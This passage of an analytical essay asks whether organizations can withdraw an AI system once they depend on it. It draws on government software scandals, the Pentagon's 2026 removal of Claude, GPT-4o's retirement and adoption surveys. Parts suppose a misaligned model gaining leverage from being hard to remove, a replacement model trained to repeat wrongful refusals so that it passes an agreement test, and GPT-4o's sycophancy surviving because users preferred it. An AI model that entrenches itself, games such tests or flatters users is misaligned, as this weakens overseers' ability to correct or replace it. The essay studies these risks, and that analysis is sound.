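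| | Horizon | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the harmful practice lasted | About 16 years, with many convictions standing until 2021 or later | A little over 4 years | Just under 2 years |
| Who could have ended it | The Post Office, or the government that owned it | Ministers and the department | The state agency |
| What pushed them to act | A legal warning in 2013 ended most prosecutions, and a group lawsuit exposed the faults | Legal advice and a test case in court | A lawsuit and complaints from claimants |
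| What remained in use | The software itself | The underlying benefits and tax systems | The software, without automatic fraud findings |

In all three cases, the adopter kept the underlying software and ended the practice by changing what the computer's output could be used to authorize. This supports the claim that adopters can withdraw access even from a system they can't remove. Robodebt was particularly easy to stop because it was a simple calculation added to older systems, and hardly anything depended on its results except the budget, in which the government had counted the expected repayments as savings.

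The cases give less support to the idea that adopters will withdraw access once they learn of a fault. The Post Office and the Australian government received warnings years before they acted. Lawsuits made a large difference because they turned harm to other people into a problem for the adopter. The Australian government's income averaging was much easier to challenge in court than the Post Office's Horizon system, because anybody could check a sum against a payslip, whereas subpostmasters needed technical records that Fujitsu held.

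Three scandals are too few to show that harm usually lasts longer in deeply integrated systems, and all three are cases that somebody exposed. Agencies may have caught many similar faults during testing, and other faulty systems may still be running because the people they harm haven't worked out what is happening.

### When persistence could become leverage

A computer system can stay in use for decades without gaining anything that would help a misaligned system. The Master File was very hard to remove, but it could not resist changes to its rules. Programmers could alter much of what it did, and they rewrote parts of it whenever Congress changed the tax code. Horizon also stayed in use after the harm had mostly stopped. A misaligned claims model would benefit from being as hard to remove as the Master File only if its aim survived the updates.

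The old system's behavior could also outlive its code, because the replacement had to match its output. This is probably the more worrying lesson of the Master File. If the benefits office tested a new claims model by checking that it agreed with the old one, it would reject an honest model for approving people whom the old model had wrongly refused. A vendor could then train the new model to refuse them as well so that it passed the test. The misaligned pattern would survive a complete change of software and vendor, even though neither model had any leverage. If the office still had experienced caseworkers, it could guard against this by having them review some of the old refusals afresh.

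In the Horizon case, Fujitsu had the usable leverage, since the software itself couldn't bargain. Fujitsu could decline to extend the contract or ask for more money, and the Post Office couldn't close its branches while it looked for another supplier. The £41 million extension gives some idea of what an adopter will pay to avoid an interruption, though much of that money presumably covered the cost of running the service. The IRS's Master File processed returns the same way whether or not the agency was planning to replace it, so we can't tell from old software whether a misaligned AI system would exploit the same dependence.

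## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn

Old government software is hard to replace partly because no other product does quite the same job. AI models should be easier to exchange, since several companies sell models that take instructions in plain language and can do much the same work. The US military's removal of Claude in 2026 tested this. Claude had been the only AI model on the military's classified networks, and many of the people who used it wanted to keep it. OpenAI's withdrawal of a popular model from ChatGPT in August 2025 was a different kind of test. Users were so upset that OpenAI announced the model's return three days later.

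### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, first used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Late that year, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports. Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and no other AI model was authorized for classified work until early 2026.

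*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. The software company Palantir had also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which supplies the military with intelligence analysis and helps it select targets.

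The military used Claude to read large amounts of material but let it make few decisions. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who now studies military AI at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software and was not connected to weapons. The benefits model decides claims itself, whereas the Pentagon did not have to take decisions back from Claude, which should have made Claude easier to remove.

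Anthropic did some of the integration work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described the company as "deeply embedded" and said its rivals had done less to win customers by sending engineers to work with them. He made these remarks on a podcast while explaining how the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

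### The dispute over use limits

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a sign that the company might restrict their access. Michael said he imagined the software going down or refusing an instruction during the next raid. He took this worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized that they depended on one supplier with no alternative.

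Discovering that Claude would be hard to replace gave them a reason to line up replacements. Michael contacted OpenAI, brought in Elon Musk's company xAI, and began trying to get Google's models approved as well. According to the entrenchment argument, adopters will put up with more from a system that is hard to remove. These adopters instead tried to make removal easier, although they only looked at how hard it would be after a scare.

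Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept the new terms by February 27; Anthropic refused on February 26.

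On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports. He made the formal determination on March 3. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by September 2.

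Anthropic had a lot of potential leverage at this point, because the military was using Claude to help identify targets in its war with Iran. It could have threatened to switch Claude off, but Amodei instead offered to keep the models available for as long as the military needed them, on the terms Anthropic had already proposed. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company repeated that it would work toward a smooth transition and promised to fight the designation in court. So we can't infer from this case how much the Pentagon would have conceded to a vendor that used its position ruthlessly.

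### Slow-rolling and spreadsheets

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. In March, Air Force Times published a Reuters report based on conversations with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous. One Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers would lose the agents they had built to search huge amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

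Other staff complied straight away, and some of their work got harder. One official said people had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs like querying large datasets. The official thought the change was wasteful but said "no one wants to end their career over this".

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, warned that any replacement would need certification for classified networks, which he estimated could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven because they contained prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

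Replacing the model itself was simple, according to a source close to Palantir, and Scientific American put the time at minutes. The security reviews took longer, as did the integrations, which engineers had to take apart one at a time. Users would also have to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model made. People who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers to double-check, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A benefits office that changed models would face the same problem, especially in the first few weeks.

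Smaller organizations moved faster. Within days of the ban, ten defense start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defense work and begun replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They had large contracts to lose and presumably fewer systems built around Claude to replace.

### The end of use

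Pentagon officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on June 8, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, eight days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). It is unclear whether his estimate refers to systems, users or tasks.

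*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but reportedly ran late because Claude was part of several systems. The Korean article puts the delay at about two months, though October 5 was only five weeks after the end of August. The removal took at most seven months from the March 6 order.

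Meanwhile, two courts reviewed the designation and disagreed. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim". On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, reviewing a designation under a different law, upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

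The lawsuits had little bearing on whether the Pentagon could stop using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lin's ruling left the military free to choose another provider. Anthropic was contesting the label and the wider ban that came with it, and did not claim a right to remain a provider.

### When did Maven stop using Claude?

Maven matters most for the entrenchment argument because people had built so much on top of Claude there. Published accounts don't fully agree on when Maven changed over.

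Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact. Sankar did not say when. But the Pentagon was still testing replacements in June. The report of the BBC's story lists Maven among the places where the military used Claude, and attributes the late finish to the number of systems that contained it.

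These accounts can all be true if Maven moved first and less prominent systems caused the delay. The phrase "months ago", used in early September, suggests that Maven had switched by July at the latest. The June report is about classified systems in general, so Maven could have switched before then. On this reading, the most deeply integrated system was one of the quickest to change, probably because Palantir had a contract to protect and engineers to assign to the job.

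However, Michael and Sankar may have meant only that Maven had stopped sending requests to Claude. Palantir could have made that change in minutes while users spent the rest of the summer rebuilding their workflows. Both men also had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael was responsible for much of it, and Sankar said in the same interview that customers' ability to switch between models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Nobody has published a log showing when Maven last called Claude, which would settle when the requests stopped. The best estimate is that Maven changed models by midsummer and some rebuilding continued after that.

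### Was the removal slow or fast?

The Pentagon declared Claude a risk to national security, then kept using it for months, in a war, to help identify targets. People who think adoption can entrench a system could cite this as evidence. The Pentagon missed its deadline even though the president had ordered the change, staff feared for their careers if they disobeyed, and OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within hours of the announcement. Few adopters are better placed to force a change. A regional benefits office, with less money and much less authority over its suppliers, would probably take longer.

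The objector could answer that any protection removal costs gave Claude lasted only a few months, since the whole process took about half as long as Saunders's estimate for certification alone. The British Post Office, by comparison, is still running Horizon almost seven years after the High Court's ruling. The Pentagon's leaders also went ahead even though their specialists thought the move was a mistake. One contractor said career IT staff hated it because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

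The objector's reading is stronger for this case, mostly because the Pentagon chose the six-month period itself, and its leaders were worried about what Anthropic might refuse to allow in future, not about anything Claude was doing at the time. Under the removal rule, an adopter that expects little harm during the wait has good reason to take its time. If analysts had caught Claude distorting intelligence reports, the Pentagon could have disconnected it that day and put up with using spreadsheets instead. So the seven months don't show how long the Pentagon would keep a model it believed was misleading it.

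The military had used Claude on classified networks for only about 15 months when the dispute broke out. Analysts who had worked without it still had their jobs and most of their skills. By contrast, programs that depended on the IRS's Master File had accumulated over decades.

### Quality, familiarity and the job itself

Many users thought Claude was better than the alternatives, so their reluctance to give it up doesn't prove that integration was keeping it in use. One contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. People would resist losing a better tool even if they had built nothing on it. The staff who were delaying its removal to protect their workflows are better evidence of integration, but Reuters doesn't say how many there were.

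By September, Michael claimed that Maven's users now liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI and xAI had released better models during the phase-out, which made it easier to leave Claude. Duncan Sabien's essay for MIRI would predict this, with adopters readily switching to better models. The removal might have taken longer if Claude had stayed clearly ahead.

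One official's experience shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the government platform, GenAI.mil, couldn't run the official's agents or read the official's inbox. A model as good as Claude might have been just as slow with the same restrictions.

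The removal of Claude showed that system dependence was weak, but it barely tested function dependence, because the Pentagon stopped using AI only for the jobs that went back to Excel. It now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. If anything, its reliance on AI has grown. Another official told Vincent they refused to look at any work that staff hadn't put through AI at least once. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, or 4,000 hours of work at 40 hours a week, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Sankar is selling the product, but if the real saving is even a tenth as large, the military would find it very hard to go back to human planners.

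Changing vendors didn't fully remove what the Pentagon objected to, either. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the demand for unrestricted use, then, after a backlash from the public and its own staff, added limits on surveillance like the ones Anthropic had wanted. Although these limits came from people rather than from a hidden fault in a model, they show how rival products can share a feature the customer was trying to escape.

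Nobody in the dispute alleged that Claude had tried to make itself necessary. Michael feared that a rogue developer at the vendor might "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions. The appeals court's majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The fear that a model would stop working when people needed it is almost the reverse of entrenchment.

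### GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is a cleaner test in one respect, because the replacement was more capable. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o and other older models. Users complained at once, some because they had lost a tool their work depended on and others because they felt they had lost a friend. By August 10, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4o would come back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him admitting that it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models "that users depended on in their workflows".

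Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected every public English-language post on X that used the protesters' hashtag, #keep4o, between August 6 and 14. There were 1,482 posts after duplicates were removed. Two researchers read them all and marked which of ten themes each one contained. About 13 percent of the posts described dependence at work, such as a business built around GPT-4o's style. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion.

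Only 93 posts did both, while 309 expressed only attachment and 99 mentioned only work. The people who protested were therefore tied to GPT-4o mostly by affection, not by the kind of integration work that the benefits office put into its model. Affection requires no effort or spending by an institution, and a rival product may not be able to satisfy it however well it performs.

Some of the work-related posts fit the entrenchment argument closely. People said they had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks, working out how to prompt it and building routines around its answers. Others objected mainly to losing the choice to use it. Lai found that posts describing a forced loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights, and argues that taking the choice away turned private complaints into a collective protest. The study can't show that this caused the protest, because it compares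 posts written at the same time and has no group of users who kept the choice.

The percentages also don't measure how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. The posts came from 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each, and the account owners had chosen to join a campaign. Nearly three fifths of the posts contained none of the ten themes.

GPT-5 was more capable overall, and OpenAI called it the company's most advanced model, but many protesters found it less creative and less pleasant to deal with. GPT-4o may have been the better product for people who wanted help with fiction or company in the evening, so quality could still explain some of the protests. But the case does rule out the simplest explanation, that people wanted the old model because it was generally more capable.

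OpenAI wanted to remove GPT-4o and its users wanted to keep it, the reverse of the vendor and user roles in the Pentagon case. This matters for misalignment because the developer will often be the first to find a fault. Platformer notes that OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them, so some of what people missed may have been a fault that OpenAI was trying to correct. Users' preference for flattering models could protect such a fault without the model planning anything. GPT-4o got its reprieve because people liked how it behaved and OpenAI wanted to keep them as customers.

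The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then about 0.1 percent of users were choosing it. That share understates how many people would have been content to keep it, because after August they had to select it in place of the default. Of 700 million users, 0.1 percent is 700,000 people, but that was far too few to stop the company a second time. By making GPT-4o optional first, OpenAI had let most of its users move to other models before removing it.

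Advance notice may matter as much as how attached people are to a model. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would retire three Claude 3 models, and shut off access two months later. About 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco, with eulogies and a ritual to resurrect the model, but Anthropic didn't bring the models back. Claude had fewer users than ChatGPT and these were older models, so notice isn't the only difference between the two cases. Platformer recommends that AI companies give several months' warning except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Withdrawal would be hardest in those exceptional cases, because a company that discovered a dangerous fault would have to act without the notice that seems to keep protests small.

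Lai reviews earlier research on companion apps, which suggests that people can sometimes move an attachment to another product. When one such app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion's personality on a different service. Others believed that their companion existed only in that app, and grieved as if it had died. In the terms used for the benefits office, only the first group had a fallback.

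### Losing access overnight

Italy briefly came closer to leaving people without AI than the Pentagon or OpenAI did. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries around the time of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Output in Italy fell by about 50 percent relative to the other countries in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

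Output recovered in only two days, but the programmers hadn't necessarily gone back to working without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so part of the recovery probably came from people who had regained access. Some of the output may have been lost because they spent time regaining it. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, so few of them could have forgotten how to program. Lambiotte's model would predict an easy return to working without it under those conditions.

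The 50 percent figure is also fragile. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban briefly increased the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' output, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. If beginners did better without ChatGPT, at least some of them had been relying on a tool that wasn't helping them, which would weaken the claim that people integrate only what serves them. The effect was short-lived, though, and the early version of ChatGPT was much worse at programming than current models.

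Outages also let researchers observe a sudden loss, because users don't choose when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao used them to study investors in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024). Trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down, and it fell more for companies that had just released news, which is when investors would most want help reading it. This is good evidence that some investors had come to use ChatGPT in their decisions, but weaker evidence that they couldn't manage without it, since someone who expects the service back in two hours may sensibly wait.

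An outage is limited evidence of how much an institution would lose by removing an AI system, because it shows only the loss during the first few hours, before anyone has hired staff, relearned a skill or signed up with a rival. A benefits office that lost its model for an afternoon would probably let the claims pile up. To find out whether it could do without the model, the office would have to switch it off for several weeks, stop staff from using a substitute, and record how many claims they decided correctly each week.

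### The cases compared

| Case | Fallback | Time to remove | Who resisted | What replaced it | Dependence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Rival models that needed approval, and manual work | Up to 7 months from the order | Staff and contractors who used it | Models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and others | System; function only where staff returned to Excel |
| Claude at ten defense start-ups, 2026 | Rival models | Days to cut back, longer to replace | No reported resistance | Another AI service | System |
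| Three Claude 3 models, 2025 | Newer Claude models and rivals | 2 months from the announcement | A small group of devoted users | Newer models | System |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | GPT-5 and rival chatbots | Immediate, but reversed within days; final removal 6 months later | Users attached to it or dependent on it for work | GPT-5 and later models | System, including emotional attachment |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Working without it, or getting around the block | Immediate, for about 4 weeks | Users who got around the block | Nothing official | Function, but only partly because many people regained access |
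| ChatGPT outages | Waiting, working without it, or using a rival | Immediate, usually for hours | Nobody | Usually nothing | Function, but only for hours |

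## Surveys and usage records of integration and access

Most organizations that use AI have built far less around it than the Pentagon had built around Claude. They pay for a subscription, some staff use it to write and look things up, and their procedures stay much the same. A smaller group, mostly large firms, has reorganized work around AI. The first two premises of the entrenchment argument, that adopters give a system access and then reorganize around it, are therefore true of some adopters but not yet of the typical one.

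### How many organizations use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. In the second half of October 2026, 25.0 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent about a year earlier, according to figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Between those dates, an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share fell only from 24.6 to 24.2 percent when the wording changed, so the new name probably didn't confuse many people.

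Large businesses are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent in each size group below 50 employees.

Other counts are far higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. In the consulting firm McKinsey's global survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly use it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for AI, but this figure comes from the records of Ramp, a payments company whose customers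 may not be typical.

| Source of the figure | Share using AI | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey, October 2026, from Kent Applied | 25.0% of US employer businesses | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Executives in four countries, from Yotzov and colleagues | 69% of firms | The firm actively uses AI |
| Ramp payments, September 2026 | 55.9% of US businesses in the sample | Paid for an AI product that month |
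| McKinsey survey, May to June 2026, from Tinkoff and colleagues | Nearly 90% of respondents | Regular use in at least one function |

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) attributes such gaps between adoption estimates to differences in who was surveyed, what counted as adoption and when the survey was done. For example, more than a third of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. But firm size can't explain the whole gap. In late 2025, the executives' survey put adoption among US firms at 78 percent, while the Census Bureau's figure was about 18 percent, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

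None of these counts distinguish a business that asked a chatbot to improve one letter from a business that can't operate without AI. They are good evidence that people find AI useful enough to try, which neither side of the argument disputes.

### The federal inventory

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year. The 2025 list, published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compares this with 1,757 the year before, an increase of 105 percent. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 for the earlier year, which would make the increase about 69 percent.

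Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably came from agencies both using more AI and listing more of it, and also from NASA. NASA listed 425 uses, about 24 times as many as a year earlier, and accounts for between a fifth and a third of the government-wide increase, depending on which baseline is right.

Only 1,818 of the entries describe systems that agencies have deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop reports that most entries are still pilots or at an earlier stage, although the number in everyday use has grown. A pilot is usually easy to stop because the agency also still does the job the old way. The many early-stage entries fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that institutions adopt AI slowly.

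The inventory can't show how deeply an agency depends on any of these systems. A model that decided every benefits claim would be a single entry, just like a chatbot that answers questions about parking. Agencies are supposed to mark "high-impact" uses, which must meet minimum risk-management standards, but FedScoop found that disclosure of these uses varies widely between agencies. Those entries would be the best place to look for entrenchment, so the uneven disclosure makes it harder to detect.

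### Having a tool and building a process around it

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10 percent of those asked. Among businesses using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most often in sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. They were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing. A bakery could still sell bread the day after losing the AI that writes its advertisements.

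The Census Bureau also asked businesses what they had changed in order to use AI, which is close to asking about integration labor. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that most AI-using businesses had not changed their operations. The rest had mostly developed new workflows or trained their current staff. Nationally, 10.1 percent of AI-using businesses had replaced a task that an employee used to do, though most of these had replaced only a few tasks, and 16.1 percent had replaced existing software or equipment.

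So a typical adopter can still fall back on its staff, who do the job with some help from the system and could do it without. This is strong evidence that adoption alone does not entrench a system, at least in the first year or two.

But the businesses that integrate AI more deeply look more like the benefits office. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that businesses that used AI in more functions, and invested more in operations to support it, were more likely to have cut jobs because of it. After accounting for these two factors, individual workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of AI, and the correlation doesn't show that integration caused the cuts. Still, it is what we would expect if the second premise were true, because integration and the loss of human fallback appear in the same firms.

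More large organizations may soon be in this position. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents from large organizations who were scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share from smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. About 6 percent of respondents were from organizations that attribute at least 5 percent of their profits to AI. Tinkoff and colleagues report that these organizations fundamentally redesigned their workflows, whereas others fitted AI into existing ones. McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign, and a well-run company might be good at both redesigning work and making money. Managers who believe the finding still have a reason to make changes that will be hard to undo.

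Businesses have so far been better at predicting their use of AI than its effect on their staff. In the winter of 2025–26, about 22 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and by July 2026 almost exactly that share were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found the same for the first half of 2025. By contrast, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and only about half that share now report that it did. Businesses evidently find it easier to buy AI than to replace staff with it. The lower savings have a benefit for an adopter worried about entrenchment, because the office keeps its caseworkers longer than its managers had planned.

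### Engineers inside the customer's office

AI companies increasingly send their own staff to do the integration. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, describes a forward-deployed engineer as a software engineer who alternates between working in a customer's team and on their employer's product. Palantir pioneered the role, and until 2016 it employed more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers.

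Other companies have since copied it. Lee (2026), in *The hottest new AI job*, reports that engineers in Singapore work inside banks, hospitals, ports and factories to build custom AI systems. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, puts the pay in the United States at more than $188,000 a year. According to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, Amazon's cloud business has announced a $1 billion organization that will place thousands of engineers with customers, and OpenAI has set up a separate company for deployment.

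AI companies wouldn't spend this much if their products were easy to deploy. The hiring is therefore good evidence for the premise that people supply much of what an AI system needs before it can do an organization's job. It also suggests that adopters don't lock themselves in entirely on their own, since the vendor does some of the work that creates the lock-in and has its own reasons to do it.

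When a vendor pays for the integration engineers, its model becomes cheaper for the customer to adopt, though not necessarily to replace. If only those engineers understand the connections they built, the customer will have to pay somebody to work them out before it can replace the model. This kind of dependence gives leverage to the vendor rather than the model, as happened with the Post Office and Fujitsu.

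A rival that wants the benefits office's business can use the same practice and send two engineers of its own to rebuild the connections for free. Customers with large contracts will get this offer more often than small ones, so large adopters are probably less dependent on a single product than the amount of custom work would suggest, though embedded engineers do little to reduce function dependence.

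### What integration costs

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in 2021 why a useful technology can seem unproductive at first. As the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) summarizes their argument, firms have to reorganize, train workers and change processes before the gains show up in output. Measured productivity may stagnate or fall during this period and rise afterward, forming a J-shaped curve. Meanwhile the firm builds up intangible capital, meaning valuable procedures, skills and arrangements that have no physical form.

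McElheran and colleagues (2025) found early losses of this kind among firms that adopted industrial AI between 2017 and 2021. The losses varied with a firm's age and business strategy. Large established firms were better placed to benefit because they already had more of the supporting organization that AI requires. But they also faced higher adjustment costs than younger, more adaptable firms.

Intangible capital matters to the entrenchment argument because an adopter can lose it by removing the AI. For example, an office with no model has no use for a procedure for checking a model's decisions. Much of this capital would survive a change of vendor, though, so it mostly adds to function dependence.

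Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. These firms may be at the bottom of the J-curve, still building intangible capital, or they may have hardly started. The second explanation seems more likely for most of them, because the surveyed executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and most AI-using businesses in the Census Bureau's data had not changed how they operate.

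Spending is also split between a few heavy users and everyone else. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked US executives what their firms spend on AI, including software, hardware, training and support from IT staff. Firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. But more than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee, while the top tenth planned at least $2,800. At $40 an hour, $200 would pay for five hours of an employee's time, so the typical firm is either doing very little integration or not counting the hours its staff put into it.

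The survey doesn't separate the cost of the technology from the cost of fitting it in. For the benefits office, the first year might look like this, using Fore's figure for engineers' pay and guesses for the rest:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses | 100 caseworkers at $1,000 each | $100,000 |
| Connecting the records | Two engineers for six months at $188,000 a year each | $188,000 |
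| Training | 40 hours per caseworker at $40 an hour | $160,000 |
| New procedures | 1,000 hours of managers' time at $60 an hour | $60,000 |

Integration costs $408,000, about four times as much as the licenses. The office pays for licenses every year, so its total spending on them would match the cost of integration after about four years if it never had to repeat the integration work. Licenses and integration together come to $5,080 per employee, which would put the office well inside the top tenth of firms in the survey. An office could easily spend several times more on integrating AI than on buying it, but few firms seem to spend that much.

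The $408,000 also doesn't measure what the office would pay to remove the system. Switching to a rival model would mean paying again for much of the engineers' work but for far less training, while going back to deciding claims by hand could cost much more than $408,000. What an adopter spent to install a system is therefore a poor guide to what it would pay to leave.

### How much access people give agents

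Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, widen its access more often than new users do. The agent asks its user to approve each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while people with 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time.

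Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, stopping it in around 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between starting and stopping. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it fits the objection's claim that access follows good performance. Approving every step may not have been much of a safeguard anyway, since people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they are approving, as Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

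However, users can interrupt an agent without having caught a hidden fault. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted Claude to add missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or to stop it when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Programmers can often tell quickly whether code works, but a manager at the benefits office would have much less to react to.

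The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect which users kept using the tool. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the tool had probably stopped using it long before that point. Following the same users over time would show how far each loosened control, and whether they tightened it again after a bad experience, as the objection predicts they would.

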